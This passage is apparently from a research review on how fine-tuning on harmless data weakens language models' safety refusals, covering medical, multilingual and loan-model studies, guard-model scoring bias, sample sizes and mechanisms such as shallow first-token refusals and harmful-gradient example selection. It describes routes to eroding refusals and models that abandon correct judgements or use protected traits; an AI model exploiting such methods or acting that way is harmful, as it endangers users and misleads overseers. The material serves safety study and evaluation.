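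- Preference optimisation after the domain training changed almost nothing. Its loss stayed at about 0.693, which is −log σ(0), the value for a model that favours neither answer in a pair. The model had learned nothing from the pairs.
- Mixing the preferred answers into the domain data raised attack success by 9.6 points on average, and by 44.7 points for Gemma on clean healthcare data. The results were also erratic. With clean finance data, Gemma's three seeds gave 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%.
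- Adding half of a separately trained "safety" adapter to the domain adapter raised attack success by only 1.3 points, but it cost Gemma another 3.8 points of truthfulness.

The safety data is the likely cause. Most of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF are helpful replies to ordinary questions, and few are refusals. When Paramkusham applied the safety adapter to Gemma without any domain training, attack success rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. So the experiment shows that these examples were the wrong choice for repairing safety, but it provides little evidence about repairs that train on real refusals.

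The small average is limited evidence because Paramkusham used direct requests without jailbreak tricks, scored the responses with a keyword search, and ran no significance tests. Still, the study's design is sound where Cisco's is unclear, and its results show that harmless domain training doesn't have to destroy a small model's refusals.

### Medical models can become safer or less safe

Many organisations download a model that somebody else has adapted. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that they often have neither the original training recipe nor the money to redo the safety training. They need to know how published domain models compare with their general counterparts.

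For medicine, the answer varies by model. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and sent each 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. Fourteen of the 72 were medical models, which the researchers paired with general models from the same families.

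Seven of the fourteen medical models broke the principles less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models broke them 3.4 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were safer than the Llama models they came from, whereas Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than the matching Gemma 3 in the version with 4 billion weights, but safer in the version with 27 billion.

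Medical training could have affected individual models even though the average change is near zero, because rises and falls cancel out. But the average does mean that a buyer can't judge a model's safety from the word "medical" on its download page. The test also left limited room for safety to get worse, since the Llama models broke the principles in 80.7% of cases on average. If any of the medical models started from pretrained-only weights, comparing it with a chat model has the same weakness as Cisco's comparison.

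Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, studied the question on a larger scale. They analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, models they had adapted themselves under controlled conditions, and the starting models. The changes in measured safety were large, and the same adapted model often did better than its starting model on some safety tests and worse on others. This finding is harder to act on than Nakao and Takemoto's, because an organisation has to decide which test resembles its own use before it can compare models and choose the safest.

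A medical model can also become less dependable without any change in its refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. Both did about as well as much larger models when the case notes were tidy. The researchers then added complications. In one set of 40 cases, the patient contradicted the evidence, for instance by denying drinking when blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver damage.

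Qwen3-8B abandoned 27.3% of its originally correct judgements in these cases (about 9 of 33), and the medical version abandoned 50% (about 14 of 28). A simple comparison of these small samples gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the gap could be chance. The medical version also reversed itself more often when deciding which problem was most urgent (29.4% against 21.1%). Shen and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning systematically damages a model's stability, but a single pair of models can't support such a general claim. Their result still points to a risk that a list of questions about bombs would not detect.

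*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) argues that specialisation can make an unsafe answer more specific and usable. Refusal counts can miss this third problem, because two models that refuse equally often could still differ in how much harm their other answers do.

### The language of the training data and of the test

Most of these tests were in English. An organisation in Lisbon or Delhi will probably train on documents in its own language, and its users may write in that language or in English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested how much this matters. They had a model write 1,000 harmless prompts and answers in the style of Dolly, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated the set into eight other languages. They then trained six small chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen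 families on each language version. The study covers 357 models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, counting repeated runs, different settings and the starting models.

The safety test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, given in English and in the language of training. Native speakers corrected the translations. For three of the nine training languages, the table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied with the English requests after one pass of training.

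| Model | Before | Trained in English | Trained in Portuguese | Trained in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The training data had the same content in every column, but translating it into Hindi increased the rise for Llama from 4 points to 16. Qwen moved the other way, though this probably doesn't mean it became safer. It also became less likely to answer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training had damaged this very small model overall.

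An English test can misrepresent how a model behaves in another language. After training in Hindi, Llama 3.2 1B complied with more harmful English requests than before but fewer Hindi ones, down from 23.0% to 13.7%. Gemma-3 4B barely changed when trained and tested in English. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Yet English tests of the models trained in other languages generally showed less compliance than before. This case is more worrying because a developer who tested only in English might have concluded that the training had made the model safer.

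When tested in the language of their training, the 1-billion-weight models complied more in the languages with the most text online, such as Chinese and Spanish. Some of the low figures may therefore reflect a poor grasp of the language instead of good refusals. Translation errors may also have affected some results. Reviewers found that 17% of the Irish training examples they sampled were inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% for any other language. For tests not in English, a program translated the replies into English before another model judged them.

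### Why some studies find large losses and others small ones

Differences in method don't explain all of this disagreement, because the effect can also vary within a single study. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same recipe, one pass of LoRA training on harmless data, for 16 combinations of model and data. It measured refusals on seven tests and averaged the results. The table shows the change in that average in percentage points.

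| Starting model | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

The average loss is 23.5 points, about seven times the rise in attack success that Paramkusham found. Each result comes from a single run, and Paramkusham's results varied from seed to seed, so chance may explain the smaller differences in the table, though it is less likely to explain the larger ones.

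The effect on refusals clearly depends on the starting model. The same kind of code training left Qwen3-4B's refusal rate unchanged but cut Llama 3.2 3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%. A model's initial refusal rate is a poor predictor of how much it will fall. Llama 3.1 8B started at 80.3%, close to Llama 3.2 3B, but its rate fell less than half as much after code training. Larger size may help a little, since Hawkins and colleagues also saw smaller changes in their models with 3 and 4 billion parameters than in their smallest ones.

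The effect also depends on the data. Training on maths hardly affected any of the four models, while training on Dolly lowered each one's score by at least 26 points. This suggests that Qi and colleagues happened to choose a kind of harmless data that weakens refusals. But narrow data can weaken them too. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, training on 5,000 exchanges with a booking service's customers cut the share of firm refusals from 42.6% to single digits.

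Much of Paramkusham's data resembled a maths set more than it resembled Dolly, since many of the answers were an option, a label or a short extract. A model that learns to reply "C" to exam questions gets little practice at writing willing, detailed answers. This explains at best part of why the losses were small, because Gemma lost most on healthcare, where every question had a fixed set of answers, and less on finance, which included open questions.

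Training strength explains less of the gap than one might expect, because Paramkusham's training was about as strong as the stronger setting Hawkins and colleagues used (α/r = 8). Their rough measure of strength, the learning rate times LoRA's scaling factor α/r, is 0.0004 for that setting and peaks at 0.0004 for Paramkusham, whose training also made three passes through at least nine times as many examples. Lowering α/r to 2 did reduce the damage to Gemma-3 1B trained in English, where compliance rose from 30.2% to 44.1% instead of 65.5%.

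The format of the prompts is a more promising explanation. Paramkusham trained the models with one prompt template but tested them with the chat template that came with each model. Training may partly tie new behaviour to the format used in training, so testing in the original format could bring back more of the original refusals. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, kept the standing instruction the same in training and testing. Paramkusham lists controlling the template as a known way to protect safety, but didn't test its effect on these models. If the explanation is right, an organisation that uses its training template in its product could see a larger loss of refusals than Paramkusham measured.

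The choice of test alone can change the conclusion. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, the test that Paramkusham used, but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another common test. Neither test is consistently harder, since the order was reversed for Llama 3.2 3B, which Seth and colleagues trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. That model's refusals fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench and from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench. Its score on medical exam questions fell by only 1.9 points, so a hospital tracking only accuracy would not have noticed the drop in refusals.

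A general safety test can also miss the harm that matters most in the model's actual job. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. Its refusals on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop many teams would accept. The model already did poorly on prompts that pushed it to break fair-lending rules, and it did worse after training. Refusals on those prompts fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of replies that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages fit a test of only 24 prompts, in which case refusals fell from two to zero and biased replies rose from 16 to 23.

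## How far can a safety test of an adapted model be trusted?

In a before-and-after safety test, the tester chooses a list of harmful prompts, has the starting model and the adapted model answer them, passes the answers to a scorer and compares the two totals. The comparison works if training changed only how readily the model helps with harmful requests. But training also changes the length and phrasing of the model's answers, and sometimes whether it can still write a full sentence, and each of these can change the totals.

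### The prompts

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets: general instructions, school maths problems, science questions with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and true-or-false reading questions. They used four LoRA settings and saved a version after each of five passes through the data, which produced 400 adapted versions. They tested these on 1,840 harmful prompts from four published sets and used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to label the answers as safe or unsafe.

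Two of the prompt sets gave opposite results for Llama 3.1 8B after maths training. The final version gave far fewer unsafe answers than the starting model on SORRY-Bench, but more on 500 prompts that the researchers had selected for clearly harmful intent. This may be because SORRY-Bench also covers milder topics, such as political persuasion and unqualified legal advice. Khan and colleagues saw similar disagreements between tests across their 100 models.

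Unsafe answers also varied with the amount of training, generally becoming more common during the first one or two passes through the data and then less common. A company would probably choose one of the final versions, which usually did best on the task, so a test after one pass could make its model look less safe than it is. However, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that harm stayed high or kept growing over five passes. The only safe rule is therefore to test the exact version that will be used.

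### Decoding and repeated runs

Decoding is how a program picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks a less probable one, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

Fraser and colleagues measured how much such details matter. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on a subset of Alpaca of the same size, and repeated every training run with five random seeds, which determine, among other things, the order of the training examples. They scored the models with SORRY-Bench.

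At temperature 0.7, one adapted Llama model responded to a request for abuse aimed at Asian students by scolding the user on one attempt and writing the abuse on another. Scores for a single model generally varied more between repeated tests after training than before. Retraining with a different seed also changed the result. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, Llama complied with 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. The Llama models complied more on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher who trained only one model could have found the opposite.

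Compliance rose substantially in all four combinations of model and data. However, Fraser and colleagues say they started from instruction-tuned models, but they link to the pretrained-only releases. If the links are right, the rise is little evidence that fine-tuning removes trained refusals. The findings about random variation hold either way.

Training Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions raised compliance only slightly, which suggests that the new content, not the mechanics of LoRA training, caused most of the earlier rise. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became less compliant after training on the same data. OpenAI runs its own safety checks during fine-tuning, so that result doesn't apply to a model that a company trains itself.

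A limit on answer length can also distort the comparison. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, adapted Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, and stopped its answers after 256 tokens. In one run, this cut off 34% of the starting model's Korean answers but only 8% of the adapted model's. When they regenerated the unfinished answers with a higher limit, the measured change in safety stayed almost the same. For a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, the higher limit reduced the starting model's share of flagged answers from 19.2% to 14.4%.

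A company that plans to run a compressed model should test the compressed version, because compression may change the result. Loading Tiny Aya's original weights in the 4-bit format that QLoRA uses raised the flagged share by 2.9 percentage points in a single run, while another 4-bit format made no detectable difference.

### The scorer

The simplest scorers search for refusal phrases. Curly apostrophes inflated Paramkusham's early figures and caused the same error in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), again with Llama 3.2. After the fix, the search agreed with one author's blind labels on 92% of 240 answers.

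A phrase search can misclassify answers even after the apostrophes are fixed. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes rambling, repetitive answers that contain no refusal phrase and no useful help, which the search counts as compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that a judge model rated harmless was about 34 percentage points higher than the share the search counted as refusals. The search can also count harmful answers as refusals, because some open with an apology and then provide the harmful content.

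A guard model reads the whole answer, so it should avoid these mistakes. But it can misjudge kinds of answers that were rare in its training data, and adaptation can produce such answers. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard marked unsafe in the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. The adapted versions are those that scored best on their task.

| Model | Before | After multiple-choice training | After true-or-false training |
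|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The two large rises after multiple-choice training may be less alarming than they look. When the researchers read the answers of a Qwen3 4B version trained this way, they found mostly single letters, many of which Llama Guard had marked unsafe. In another case, a user asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder. Llama 3.1 8B declined but then gave tips anyway, and its true-or-false version replied "FALSE". Llama Guard marked both answers unsafe.

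Qwen3 4B's fall to 5.2% may be just as misleading if its answers were single words. A phrase search would also misjudge such replies, because a single letter contains no refusal and so counts as a successful attack. This could explain some of the rise Paramkusham measured in Gemma after training on medical exam questions.

Even with full sentences, compliance and harm scores can move in opposite directions. As Llama 3.2 1B went from one pass to five, its compliance score rose overall while its harm score fell. Fraser and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. They asked adapted Llama and Mistral models for insults to use on a relative with different political views, and their scorer counted both replies as compliance. The Llama model made a bland remark about the economy, which a separate program rated 0.04 out of 1 for toxicity, while the Mistral model wrote a list of insults,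 rated 0.90.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity next to any safety score. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so a high value is a sign that the answers may be gibberish. They also suggest rewriting harmful prompts in the format of the task. For example, a model that answers only multiple-choice questions would be tested on harmful multiple-choice questions, which it can answer meaningfully.

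### A guard's count against human readers

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested whether a guard's count matches human judgement. They trained Tiny Aya three times, with different seeds, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They had seen the result for one seed before they registered their main predictions, so only the other two runs confirm them. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard then checked the answers to 291 harmful prompts in four languages and to about 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts per language. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over the three runs.

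| Language | Flagged before, harmful prompts | Change, harmful prompts | Change, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 | +3.7 |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 | +5.5 |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 | +7.5 |
| Swahili (not in training) | 6.2% | +0.3 | +2.5 |

The share of Korean answers to harmful prompts that were flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while the English share did not change detectably. The Korean share also reached about 18% when the team trained without any Korean, so errors in the Korean training data didn't cause the rise. Two random changes to the weights, each as large as the change from training, had almost no effect, so size alone doesn't explain the rise either.

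General damage to the model was harder to rule out. The training lowered Tiny Aya's score on ordinary tasks from 6.32 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale. The team therefore also trained the model to summarise news, which improved its summaries. Flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points, but the score on ordinary tasks fell again.

Four people then read Korean answers from one of the three runs without being told which model had written them. Three were native speakers from outside the team. The next table compares their results with the guard's count for that run.

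| Scorer | Rise in unsafe answers | Share of the guard's rise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 14.1 points | |
| Outside reader A | 6.0 points | 43% |
| Outside reader B | 10.4 points | 74% |
| Outside reader C | 9.6 points | 68% |

All three found a real rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the guard's. The fourth reader, one of the paper's authors, marked 6 answers unsafe before training and 16 after, over two batches totalling 239 prompts. Neither batch showed a significant rise by itself. The guard flagged 8 and 29 answers to the same prompts, so the rise the author found was about half the guard's.

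These readings are better evidence than the guard alone, but they are imperfect. On the same 150 prompts, reader B marked 26 of the starting model's answers unsafe and reader C marked 12. The team planned reader A's work after the author's readings didn't confirm the rise, and it never registered the work of readers B and C.

The author's marks also help explain the guard's overcount. Among answers the author considered safe, the guard flagged 4 of 245 (1.6%) from the starting model and 15 of 224 (6.7%) from the adapted model. Because its false-alarm rate rose, the guard's mistakes didn't affect both models equally and so didn't cancel out in the before-and-after comparison, as people often assume a scorer's mistakes will.

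### Correcting the count

Harmless prompts offer a cheap way to estimate the extra false alarms. After training, the guard flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean answers to them. Nikkumbh and colleagues subtract this from the rise on harmful prompts:

12.7 − 5.5 = 7.2 points

The 95% interval runs from 2.0 to 12.4. The subtraction assumes that every extra flag on a harmless prompt is caused by the adapted model's style, and that this style adds the same number of flags on harmful prompts. Neither assumption is certain. The adapted model may have refused fewer of the harmless prompts, and nobody read its answers to them to check whether any were harmful.

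The result of 7.2 points is 57% of the guard's rise, which fits the human readings. For Chinese, the same subtraction gives 4.4 − 7.5 = −3.1 points, which would mean the model became safer, even though its refusals of harmful Chinese prompts fell by 8.1 points. The subtraction is useful as a warning about the guard, but it doesn't measure harm precisely.

Tests of Granite 4.1 left it unclear whether training made the model less safe. After training, the share of Korean answers that the guard model flagged as unsafe rose by 21.1 points on harmful prompts and 13.1 points on harmless ones. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a rise of 8.0 points. On 50 prompts, Readers B and C each found about twice as many unsafe answers after training as before. Reader A found a smaller rise that could be chance. The author found no rise, but had marked more than half of all the answers unsafe. The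 team calls the rise likely but not established.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a more formal correction. People first label a sample of answers by hand, which shows how often the scorer is right. If it flags a share q₁ of the harmful answers, passes a share q₀ of the safe ones and flags a share p of all answers, the estimated true share of harmful answers is

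θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful answers and passes 95% of safe ones, and 5% of a model's answers are harmful. The guard flags 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25% of answers, nearly twice the true rate. Safe answers are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces more flags than the harmful answers do. The formula gives the true rate: (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 5%.

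Now suppose training leaves the true share of unsafe answers at 5% but changes the model's style, so the guard passes only 88% of safe answers. The guard then flags 15.9% of all answers, an apparent rise of almost 7 points. A tester who applies the formula with the guard's old error rates gets 12.8%, a rise of almost 8 points, so the correction makes the error larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this problem can reverse a result. In a comparison of two models on biology questions, using the scorer's error rates from one model's answers for both models made the better model look clearly worse. The remedy is to label answers from both the starting model and the adapted one. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a less accurate scorer, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide. Many of the changes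 in studies of adaptation are smaller than that.

### How many prompts are enough?

A small test can easily miss a real change. Suppose a starting model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts and a company wants to know if adaptation has raised this to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is

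n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. With 200 prompts per model, the chance of detecting the rise is only about 37%, so a result of "no significant change" would be very weak evidence that there was no rise. Large changes take far fewer prompts to detect, roughly 45 for a jump from 2% to 20% by the same formula.

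Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because prompts on which they behave alike can be ignored. If 4% of prompts go from a safe answer to a harmful one and 1% go the other way, about 435 prompts are enough. If none go the other way, about 260 are enough. The 291 paired prompts that Nikkumbh and colleagues used are therefore a reasonable number for finding a change of a few percentage points.

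Adding more prompts doesn't correct a biased guard or show what would happen if the company trained the model again. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are unrelated, so ten rewordings of one question add much less information than ten different questions.

### What a sound test contains

Before looking at the results, the tester should write down which version will be used, with what settings, and how large a rise in unsafe answers would be unacceptable. The original and adapted models then answer the same prompts under those settings. If users can change the temperature, the test should include the highest value they can choose, as Fraser and colleagues advise.

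Repeated training runs show whether a recipe is reliable. With one of the recipes that Paramkusham tried, the attack success rate was 2% or nearly 70% depending only on the random seed. A company that ships one finished model can test it directly, but can't assume that a retrained version will behave the same way. Extra runs on small models take little time or money. Each of the main training runs on Tiny Aya took about 80 minutes on a laptop, and all the rented computing for the study cost $39.60.

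Harmless prompts belong in every test, both to catch needless refusals and to show if the scorer may be reacting to style.

Human readers should see answers from both models in random order, without labels. Nearly all of the rise that reader A found came from 53 prompts, out of 225, where the guard's verdict changed. A small team can therefore read all of those and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to represent the full set. Reader A marked 640 answers in at most 101 minutes, so human checking is practical, but less than ten seconds per answer is very little time to judge whether instructions would really work.

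The testing software also needs checking. Nikkumbh and colleagues reported 26 faults and gaps in the tools they used. One part of SafeTune, the library that Seth and colleagues released, counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Another tool's significance test gave a p-value of about 0.5 whatever the size of the difference, so even a large loss of safety would have looked like chance.

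Finally, some tests should come from the model's job, in every language it will use. General harmful requests would not have exposed the biased loan answers found by Seth and colleagues or the abandoned medical judgements found by Shen and colleagues. A bank can write fair-lending cases from its own loan applications, and a hospital can use case notes in which the patient's account conflicts with the blood tests.

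## Why does narrow training change behaviour outside the task?

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, just as it can weaken coding skills, because the loss doesn't measure either unless the new examples include it. But the ability to refuse is often among the first to be lost. Researchers have attributed this to the original safety training, the new data, the training settings and the shape of the loss. Some narrow training also makes a model give hostile or deceptive answers to ordinary questions.

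### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training changes little more than how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The rest of the reply usually continues the refusal, because text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions. This holds even for the pretrained-only Llama 2, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the team started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

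Safety training can therefore succeed by making a few opening words more likely, without changing the rest of the answer. To test this, the team compared the next-token probabilities of the chat model (p) and the pretrained-only model (q) at each position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero where the models agree. It was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. When the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this reliance on the first few tokens as a known property of current models.

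Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model's opening words. A chat model learns to begin helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in a summarisation dataset begin with the summary itself. The model gives the first word of the summary a low probability, which produces a large loss and a large change to the weights. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that this change also affects the opening words of refusals. When they trained the chat model on summaries of messenger conversations, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, and had reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

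If the explanation is right, protecting the first few tokens should preserve refusals. The team tried a penalty that keeps token probabilities close to their original values, mainly for the first five tokens. They also tried a warm-up, which starts with a very low learning rate and raises it over ten steps. The table shows the attack success rate after training.

| Training data | No protection | Warm-up only | Penalty only | Both |
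|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

With harmful examples, the penalty accounted for most of the improvement, as the explanation predicts. A warm-up alone did nearly as well as the warm-up and penalty combined when the data was harmless. This second result suggests that large early training steps cause the damage, but it is weaker evidence that the damage happens at the opening words.

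Shallow safety training also isn't enough by itself to cause a loss of safety after fine-tuning. Google's Gemma 7B chat model showed the same pattern of divergence, and 96.7% of its replies to harmful requests opened with "I am unable". Yet fine-tuning it on each of three harmless datasets raised its attack success rate from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. The team trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, so the smaller updates could explain this result too.

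### Harmless examples with harmful gradients

The gradient of an example is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss on it fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. If a model takes one small step on example z with learning rate η, its loss on another example z′ falls by about

η ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in similar directions. If z is a harmless list of travel tips and z′ is a harmful answer, a positive product means that training on the tips makes the harmful answer more likely.

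He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this idea to rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly. An example ranked high if its gradient resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of safe replies to the same requests. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and sent it 520 harmful requests. The table shows how often its answers got the worst score for harm, averaged over five runs.

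| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 highest-ranked examples | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 lowest-ranked examples | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Many of the examples that did the most damage were lists or maths problems, and none contained anything harmful. He and colleagues' ranking worked only because it used safe replies as well as harmful answers. When they ranked examples by similarity to harmful answers alone, the lowest-ranked Dolly examples produced a rate of 47.9% and the highest-ranked 4.9%. Similarity to harmful data therefore can't be the whole explanation.

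Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether avoiding the most dangerous training examples preserves a model's safety. They trained every weight of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples. Random examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to about 76%, while those that He and colleagues' approach marked as least dangerous raised it to 52.7%. Examples chosen by a different ranking method raised it to 66.7%. Choosing less dangerous examples reduced the damage, but it was still severe. This training was unusually destructive, though. With random examples, it also cut the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 68.6 to 55.0.

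### Overlap with the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that a model more easily loses refusals it learned from safety examples resembling the task it is later fine-tuned on. Meta hasn't published the safety data for Llama 2, so the team safety-trained the pretrained-only versions themselves. For each fine-tuning task, they picked the 5,000 safety examples most similar to it, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000. They measured similarity by comparing a model's internal activations at the end of each example.

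The table shows the share of harmful answers after the later, harmless training.

| Model and later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| 7B, conversation summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| 13B, conversation summaries | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

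The least similar safety data gave the best result of the three selections in every row. But the gaps for the 7B model are 3 to 5 points on what appears to be a test of 300 prompts, so they could be due to chance. The gap for the 13B model is larger, but the model trained on the most similar examples was already less safe before the later task, with 16.7% harmful answers on average against 10.3%, which could account for much of the gap. When the later task used 100 openly harmful examples, the 7B result reversed, with 67.0% harmful answers for the most similar data and 69.7% for the least.

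Using all the safety data helped more than choosing the right 5,000 examples. An organisation that adapts a model can rarely do either, because few developers publish their safety data.

### Training that moves the weights too far

The warm-up result suggests that much of the damage comes from how a model is trained. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness rose as the learning rate increased above 0.00005, then levelled off. A low rate doesn't protect every model, since *DataRx* (2026) reports substantial losses at 0.00002 for a Mistral model whose refusals were weak to begin with. In the same paper, higher rates also gave better accuracy on most tasks, so a team that picks the learning rate by accuracy alone may pick one that damages refusals.

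LoRA limits the change when there are few training examples. Guo and colleagues found that after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 2.4%, slightly below its starting rate. When they trained every weight instead, the rate was 75.4%. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure rose to 44.8%, while the broad knowledge score fell only about three points, to 65.3.

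The choice of loss may matter as well. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with six different losses on maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and tested it with five kinds of jailbreak. Up to 50,000 tokens of training, the losses gave similar attack success rates. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens they had separated, and the rates rose fastest under supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. After 800,000 tokens of maths, two alternatives did well:

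- ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, had an attack success rate of 8.7% but a maths accuracy of only 60.0%.
- Inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour so that the model ties it to the request, had a rate of 9.3% and an accuracy of 73.5%.

The results are less clear when averaged over all the training lengths. On maths, ordinary supervised fine-tuning had a rate of 8.5%, and only ORPO did better, at 6.8%. On law, the rates for all six losses fell between 11.8% and 12.3%. The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because ORPO and direct preference optimisation were trained with unsafe answers marked as the worse ones. ORPO's advantage may come from that extra safety information rather than its formula.

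The size of the change alone can't explain why models refuse less after training. Nikkumbh and colleagues tried random changes as large as those from training, and these did almost no harm. The direction of the change must matter too.

### How curvature can bend a harmless update

A model's weights can move in billions of directions, and refusals seem to depend on a small number of them. A random update would almost entirely miss those directions. If 1,000 of them matter in a model with a billion weights, on average one millionth of the update's squared length lies in them. Training on an unrelated task is often unsafe, though by this calculation it should be safe.

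Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that an update can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still turn towards them. Their theory requires three conditions:

1. Safe behaviour is sensitive to a few directions in the weights, and falls off steeply along them.
2. The first training step has almost no component in those directions.
3. The gradient changes as the weights move, and this change has a component in the sensitive directions.

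The third condition concerns the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Write g for the gradient at the start and H for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−tg + (t²/2)Hg

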